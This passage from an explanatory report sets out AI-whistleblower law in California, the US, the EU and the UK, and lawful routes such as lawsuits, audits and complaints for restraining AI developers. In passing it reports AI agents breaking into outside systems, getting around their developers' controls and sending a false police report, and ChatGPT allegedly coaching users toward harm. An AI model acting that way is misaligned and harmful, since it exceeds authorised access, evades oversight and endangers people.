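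Reporting a breach of SB 53 is easier than reporting a danger, because the employee can compare what the company did with what the law required. Breaches include making false statements about catastrophic risk, departing from a published safety framework, and failing to publish a complete transparency report on a new model. A company also breaches the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

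LawAI considers this the law's main achievement. Before SB 53, a company's false statement about its safety framework often broke no law, so an employee who corrected it had no legal protection.

### Whom the employee may tell

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to try the company first. The attorney general runs a hotline that employees can call. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public-records law, although the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

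The list of recipients does not include the press, even when a disaster is imminent. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts whether the term includes members of Congress. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which companies must report critical safety incidents. An employee who suspects a breach of the law can report to that office under section 1102.5, which covers any government agency, but an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to go to the attorney general or a federal body.

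Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. Sharing the reports makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them.

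Anonymity may not last, however. If only a dozen people may use the channel and only two of them saw a particular test, the company can guess who wrote the report, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out. Employees need only an honest suspicion to use the channel, but they need more than that to be protected against retaliation. An employee with only a hunch can therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses them.

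### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that reporting was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other penalty. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. If the company cites poor performance, records of it from before the report would help its case.

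The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if it has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary reinstatement is valuable because a lawsuit can take years, and an AI researcher who spends those years away from current models may have trouble returning to the field. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the legal fees.

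The fines for retaliation are much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. A large damages award is a more serious threat, but it requires an employee willing to sue.

### Contractors and outside testers

SB 53 protects employees, but AI companies often give safety work to people who are not employees. A contractor may spend months trying to make a model misbehave and know more about its faults than most of the staff. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 expressly protects that contractor.

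A worker whom a company calls a "contractor" may still be an employee under California law. The state's Labor Code generally treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI company would find that hard to argue about testing AI models. A full-time tester on a long contract might therefore be protected as an employee, but would have to risk reporting before knowing whether that protection applied.

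Staff of independent evaluation organisations are in a worse position because the developer does not employ them. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protection for such organisations from SB 53 at the last minute. If a developer ignores an evaluator's warning, the law does not protect an evaluator who takes it to the board, a regulator or the public, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid all three. The omission is strange because the same law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

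### Who has crossed the 10^26 threshold

SB 53's special protections apply only if the employer counts as a frontier developer. Each of the 10^26 operations in that definition is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the total, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days.

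Engineers often estimate the number of operations in initial training as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

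Companies seldom publish these totals. On 26 January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. SpaceX bought xAI the following month. The revenue test includes affiliates, so xAI is now almost certainly a large developer too and would have to provide the anonymous channel.

Anthropic's case is less straightforward. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic appears to be counting operations much as the statute does.

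Most of those models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, but Anthropic could still be a frontier developer. A company qualifies if it has trained a single model above the threshold, even one it never released, or has started training one that it intends to take past the threshold. A reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's largest models may be above it. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it expected the law to apply.

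If SB 53 covers Anthropic, the company's covered employees can report a danger from one of its smaller models. The law's transparency rules define catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, but its whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", a wider category with no minimum amount of computation. If Anthropic had never trained or begun to train a model above the computation threshold for frontier models, only section 1102.5 would protect its employees, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would not break SB 53.

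An employee may thus need to know a secret number to find out whether the law protects a report. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. There is a good case for changing them, because as training becomes more efficient, companies can build equally dangerous models with less computation, and a fixed threshold will miss more of these models.

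### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. His lawsuit is the most prominent so far by an AI safety whistleblower, and it does not use SB 53. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has tested.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and was promoted that December. He alleges that he warned in January and July 2025 that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give people usable help with bombs or biological weapons, and that he proposed stronger tests and training to make the model refuse. He also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, and he sent the legal department a report on discrimination in August.

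Kim's supervisor was Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders. Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said AI would kill everyone anyway. According to the complaint, Musk wanted proper safety tests, but Ba ignored his instructions. Kim briefed Musk on Friday 12 September 2025 and planned to demonstrate his findings the following week. On Monday the 15th, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and fired him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected by telephone, and according to Kim, Ba later kept changing the reason for the firing.

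Ba fired Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53 and more than three months before it took effect, so Kim had to rely on older law. He claims retaliation under section 1102.5 and the related section 98.6, as well as wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract. As part of the good-faith claim, he alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting.

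The timing helps Kim. Section 98.6 presumes retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected complaint, and Kim had complained repeatedly in that period. It is harder for him to show that he reported a suspected breach of law. He cites a federal ban on distributing information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but the provision he names applies to someone who knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime, and a chatbot's developer usually knows nothing about a particular user's plans. He also cites a California provision on discrimination and AI, but the passage he quotes reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company could break. Kim only has to prove that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke one of these laws, not that it did. His claim that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased may be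 easier to defend.

SB 53 would have removed part of this difficulty. A member of the safety team is the clearest example of a covered employee, and Kim could have argued, without naming a law that xAI had broken, that help with biological weapons was a catastrophic danger. He would still have needed section 1102.5 for his complaints about racial bias, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

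xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). In October, Kim repeated his account at a New York City Council hearing, which Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, describes. A SpaceX government-relations manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, told the council that she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed this was a lie. Neither remark bears much on whether xAI retaliated. There was no reported ruling in the case as of early December 2026. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, and xAI's lawyers could use that connection to question how independent Hendrycks is as a witness.

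### What an employee can sign away

AI companies usually ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's secrets. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even if it is true and reveals no secret. These can stop someone from saying even that the company is careless.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back vested shares and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have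 been in its documents. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises.

Unnamed whistleblowers raised a different objection in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. In a letter that the Washington Post reported on in July 2024, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break that rule even if the company never sues anyone over it, because the wording alone may deter people from reporting. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

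SB 53 now applies a similar principle to AI safety. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from giving protected information to any of the four recipients SB 53 lists, or from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. The company may still forbid staff from giving its product plans to a competitor, publishing model weights or handing test records to a newspaper. Under SB 53, it may also ask them to promise not to criticise its safety record in public, although other laws limit such promises on subjects such as harassment and working conditions. It is therefore still mostly up to the companies whether to grant the "Right to Warn" signers' request on public criticism.

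A company can also sue over trade secrets, even if the employee signed nothing. Since 2016, a federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, has given immunity under federal and state trade-secret law to a person who discloses a secret:

- in confidence;
- to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer;
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers documents that a person files under seal in a lawsuit. It extends to contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out, and it lets an engineer show the records to a lawyer before deciding what to do.

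The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law, so it helps the engineer in variant A but not in variant B. It also does not excuse breaking into files that the engineer had no permission to open. Taking too many documents can put the immunity in doubt. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum proceed with its suit against an employee who had carried out boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he had taken them only to report wrongdoing. An engineer who copies a few relevant test records can show that purpose much more easily.

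### The federal bill

Federal law already protects some AI workers. For instance, it protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about a model's safety. No federal statute protects reports about dangerous AI in general.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal or otherwise acquire the technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national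 security.

This is much broader than SB 53. It covers companies of any size and requires no minimum number of deaths or amount of computation. It would treat variants A and B almost alike, since the engineer in either case could say that managers had failed to respond to a danger. The word "appropriately" would probably cause disputes, because a manager who investigates for two days and releases the model anyway has responded in some way.

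The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost wages. An employer could not use a private agreement to take these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration.

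S. 1792 is still a bill. The Senate referred it to committee, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Congress could also reduce the protection workers have now. Ganz and Koch warn that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would remove the protections in SB 53. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, since it is not an AI law.

### The European Union

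The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people than California's laws do. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees and former workers, as well as relatives or colleagues who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Organisations with at least fifty workers must normally have an internal reporting channel and respond to a report within about three months. A worker may report to an outside authority without using the internal channel first.

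The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker can go public if an outside authority has not acted in time, if there is reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. These conditions resemble the moral ones for going public. They give European employees a protection that no California statute clearly offers.

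But the directive covers only breaches of particular EU laws, not danger in general. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to breaches of that act. Before then, a worker had to connect a concern about AI to a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had come into force and had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement did not move the date in Article 87, but it leaves workers with less to report, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models in this report, began in August 2025. The AI Act presumes that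 a model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra assessment and safeguards, once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This rule may well cover Claude models that are too small for SB 53.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and still exchange messages with officials. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the channel if they cannot find anyone in the United States with the expertise to understand their concerns. This would be risky for an engineer employed in California, who probably could not use the directive to challenge a dismissal. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign authorities, so in practice the engineer's main protection would be anonymity.

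An employee in the EU has to rely on national law, because each member state implements the directive through its own legislation. Before sending a report that includes a name, the employee may want to check whether the national statute already lists the AI Act.

### The United Kingdom

British law is the most useful of these for reporting dangers that break no law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many who are not employees, if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to the health or safety of even one person, and the deliberate concealment of either. The law breached can be foreign, so the Act could protect a worker in London who reports that a California company has broken SB 53.

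The danger must already exist or be "likely", and British tribunals have sometimes taken that word to mean more probable than not. A report about a small chance of a disaster could therefore go unprotected. The engineer in variant B could answer that releasing the model without the missing results exposes people to danger now, even if an accident is improbable, or could rely on the concealment instead. A tribunal would have to decide whether either argument works.

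Disclosure to the employer is the simplest route. A worker may also go to a lawyer or to a regulator on an official list, but the regulator normally has to be responsible for the subject, and Britain has no general AI regulator. Disclosure to the press is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that the allegation is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker also needs a reason for not relying on the employer, such as an earlier report to it or a well-founded fear that it would destroy the evidence. These conditions are looser when the failure is exceptionally serious. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a protected disclosure, and a tribunal can award uncapped compensation if the employer retaliates.

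### The engineer under each law

The table assumes that the engineer is an employee in the place named and has reasonable grounds for the report. In variant A, a large frontier developer has published a false safety summary. In variant B, the developer is too small for SB 53 to cover, the false assessment is an internal document, and nobody has broken a law.

| Law | Variant A | Variant B | Who may receive the report |
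|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes, if the engineer is a covered employee | No | Attorney general; federal authority; manager; covered colleague who can investigate |
| Labor Code section 1102.5, California | Yes, for any employee | No | Government agency; manager; colleague who can investigate |
| S. 1792, United States (not in force) | Probably, as a danger the company ignored | Probably, on the same ground | Regulator; law enforcement; Congress; supervisor |
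| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Yes, if the conduct also breaches the AI Act | No | Internal channel; national authority; AI Office; press under strict conditions |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act, UK | Yes | Arguably, as danger or concealment | Employer; lawyer; listed regulator; press under strict conditions |

In California, the result in variant B depends on the size of the training run. If a frontier developer had written the same internal paper, the law would protect a covered engineer who took it to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, even though the company had broken no law. At the smaller company, the engineer could lose their job for telling a manager about the missing runs, which is the mildest step available and one that many people would say the engineer has a duty to take.

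## Lawful ways to stop or correct an AI developer

People outside an AI company have no job there to lose, so they hardly need whistleblower protection. But they have less evidence than insiders and usually need an official or a judge to act for them. In variant A, the company has published a false summary of its safety assessment. An outside researcher who buys access to the released model might see it get around its controls and notice that this contradicts the summary's claim that it never did. The researcher would still not know that the missing test runs exist. In variant B, the false assessment is internal, so an outsider would have no public statement to compare with the model's behaviour.

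The researcher can start by writing to the company. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to publish a way for people to contact it. If the company made an honest mistake, a letter may be enough.

### Incident reports to California

SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. The report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially.

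California's Office of Emergency Services has little power to act on the critical safety incident reports it receives under SB 53. It must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 doesn't authorise it to halt a model or fine a company, and only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

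Few events qualify as critical safety incidents, because most kinds require that harm has already happened. This makes the portal more useful after a disaster than before one. A false safety summary does not qualify. The researcher in variant A could try to argue that the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, but it is hard to show from outside whom a model has deceived.

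SB 53 sets no deadline for the office to respond. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so nobody outside the government can yet tell what they have achieved. The office must produce anonymised yearly summaries from 1 January 2027, but these will cover only the incidents it has reviewed, so they need not mention reports from the public that it ignored.

### Complaints to attorneys general

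Anyone can also write to a state attorney general, who can demand documents, sue for penalties and ask a court to stop a practice. This is the better choice for the researcher in variant A, because a false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. But an attorney general doesn't have to act on a complaint or explain a decision not to act.

An outsider who accuses an AI developer of breaking the rules may learn little in response. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model with high hacking ability needed those safeguards only if it could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

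Attorneys general have put more pressure on AI companies than any other officials in the United States. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to the complaint, the office can enforce the state's consumer law in the public interest, so it doesn't have to show a loss of its own.

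A federal judge returned the case to Florida state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order against developing new models without independent safeguards. In his motion he cited the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. He also argued that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

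According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access. By that account, Florida's motion did not cause the pause, because the state filed it eight days later. A spokesperson announced the pause after the filing, and it ended on 1 October.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. California sued over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed it. None of these cases has yet produced a reported order restricting what OpenAI may develop.

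An earlier negotiation changed how OpenAI is run. In 2025 the company was planning to free its business from the control of the nonprofit that had founded it. Charities, academics and former employees could not block the plan themselves, but they persuaded the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had that power, to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices. In October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on several conditions, including that a safety committee under the nonprofit could stop the release of a model.

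### Outside audits

An audit could uncover evidence that the public has no way to gather, but the public cannot order one. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that set out four commitments and no dates. They agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by Stan (2026), lists them:

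| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

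The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The controls are meant to address a real problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in unexpected ways in July.

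An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. In variant A, an auditor with access to the raw test records could compare them with the published summary and find the missing runs. An auditor who relied on the company's own assessment would miss them and might approve a false document in good faith. The firms that OpenAI invited to investigate the July break-in had agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked. The December dates cover hiring an auditor but not publishing the findings, and the auditor's client is the company it examines.

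The task force has also told the companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, by Stan (2026), quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Because the accord is voluntary, it is unclear what the task force would do about such a failure.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. If granted, the order would do more than any other route has done so far. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A private plaintiff can use this law to get a court order or recover money the defendant took, but not to win damages.

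Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most mental tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
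- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute bans the first two by name, so the plaintiffs need another legal basis for calling them illegal. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health of many people or with their use of property. Factory smoke is the usual example. The plaintiffs count computer systems as property and break-ins by AI agents as the interference.

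Besides the July break-in, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also cite what the companies' leaders have said about the danger. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

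The incidents support the claims about hacking and escape much better than they support a ban on general intelligence. A judge who accepted everything in the complaint about the July break-in could still let development continue and order OpenAI only to monitor its tests properly. The incidents at the start of the complaint concern models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX. The executives' warnings are striking, but warning that AI in general might end in disaster is not an admission that a particular product is a nuisance.

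The plaintiffs must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits claim to meet this condition because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. This argument may well succeed. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy, although it ruled that time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

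A harder problem is that California judges can decline a case under this law if deciding it would mean regulating a complicated industry. The companies could argue that the legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs could point out that, under SB 53's own terms, its duties add to those in other laws rather than replace them. That argument would preserve the nuisance claim, but it wouldn't make a judge more willing to decide whether five companies may keep developing their main products.

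These are all still allegations. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had responded. Defendants in California normally have thirty days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first replies were not due before mid-December.

### Musk v. OpenAI

One private lawsuit against an AI developer has reached a verdict. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose for profit. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who by then owned a competitor, was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

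After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust.

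It also did not consider whether OpenAI's work was dangerous. Musk's lawyers had called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, as an expert witness. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe. She considered these topics irrelevant to whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

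A judge decides the legal claim in front of them, and someone worried about extinction may only have a claim about a contract or a charity. Even if Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI could have kept training the same models under a different chief executive. The November plaintiffs' claim is about danger, so a judge could not exclude evidence of future harm as irrelevant, but could still exclude an expert's opinion as speculative. The plaintiffs are also less likely to miss a deadline, since the Unfair Competition Law allows four years and the incidents they rely on are recent.

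Musk's case was also slow. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew that suit and filed another in August. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, six months before the trial began, on the terms the two attorneys general had negotiated. The public did learn something from the sworn testimony at trial, which included that of two former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

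Courts can also make it harder for developers to slow down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit in September 2026 alleging that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The alleged victims are the companies' paying subscribers. If courts accepted the plaintiffs' argument, developers that wanted to slow down together might first need a government's permission.

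### Legislation, public statements and shareholders

A legislature can ban an activity outright, which a judge might hesitate to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Like the whistleblower bill, the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

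Only legislators can introduce a bill, but anyone can lobby them. People who want federal regulation have better prospects now because the Democrats won back control of Congress in November, although President Trump can veto what they pass. Californians can lobby their state legislature, but they have little to gain from lobbying a city council because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

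Public statements are easy to make but not binding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory announced a pause. The appeals about OpenAI's restructuring had more effect, probably because they went to two officials who could block a specific transaction.

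Shareholders have some influence over a publicly traded company. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a union fund's request for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposes but not enough to pass. At Meta and Google's parent company, founders hold most of the votes and can defeat any proposal. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks. In a November 2026 filing quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

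### Too slow, or captured by the industry

Someone who has given up on these routes can make a good case that they are too slow. Musk's suit took more than two years and ended on a question of timing. Florida's request for a temporary order had been pending for over six weeks by mid-November. An AI company can train and release several models in the time a court takes to reach a verdict on one, so a plaintiff may win an order about a product that nobody uses any more.

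The companies also influence the people meant to restrain them. They choose their own auditors, and their commitments to the White House are voluntary. Trump has so far encouraged them to police themselves, according to Swenson. In 2025 investors and executives, including Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. A complaint about a company that helps write the rules and pays for its own audits may go to someone who has reasons not to act on it.

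The claim of industry capture fits the White House accord better than it fits the states. A Republican attorney general in Florida and a Democratic one in California have both sued OpenAI, and neither needs the company's consent. Bot Mutiny lists reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the EU's AI Office has asked both for information. An industry's influence can vary widely from one body to another, so showing that one route is captured doesn't show that all of them are.

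The usual reply to the objection that lawful routes are too slow is that a slow route is still available. Some of the delay comes from hearing the accused company's answer and checking whether the accusation is true, steps that a person acting alone might skip. In an emergency, judges can also grant a temporary order within days, long before a trial.

But this reply fails if the harm would come first. If a court would need sixty days even to consider a temporary order and the company will release a dangerous model in ten, the court could not prevent that release. A route can help only if its fastest possible decision would arrive in time. That is easy to work out when the danger has a date, such as a planned release. It is much harder for someone who believes that AI will become uncontrollable at some unknown time in the next few years, because they cannot tell whether the same court would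 act soon enough.

Someone who has known about a danger since the spring but files no complaint until the week of the release is also partly responsible for the lack of time.

### When lawful routes are exhausted

How much a person must try before concluding that lawful routes have failed is disputed. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls did not require people to use up every legal means before breaking the law in protest. It was enough that earlier appeals had met with indifference, so that further ones could reasonably seem fruitless. California courts are stricter about a related question. They normally make people complete an agency's own procedure before suing, and excuse them on grounds of futility only if the agency has already declared how it will rule in their case. (Criminal courts have their own version, which asks whether a defendant had a lawful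 alternative.)

Rawls's standard seems right for acts that do little damage, and something closer to the courts' standard seems right for acts that nobody can undo. Under either standard, the evidence that lawful routes are futile has to concern the particular danger, so neither general distrust of politicians or judges nor losing is enough. If an official with the right powers examines the evidence and finds it weak, the route has worked, even if the complainant is sure that the official is wrong. That would not be true if the official had refused to look at the evidence or had a stake in the company.

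| Route | Evidence that it is futile | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to Cal OES | The office replies that the event is outside SB 53, or cannot respond before the harm is due | A few weeks of silence about a danger with no date |
| Attorney general | The office says that it has no power to act or will not use it, and no other state has a claim | A refusal to confirm or deny an investigation |
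| Outside audit | The auditor may not examine the danger, or the company ignores the findings | An auditor with full access disagrees with the critic |
| Lawsuit | Courts rule that nobody can bring such a claim, or refuse a temporary order when the harm would come before trial | A plaintiff loses by suing too late |
| Legislation | Legislators repeatedly reject any restriction, or cannot vote before the harm is due | One bill fails to pass in its first few months |

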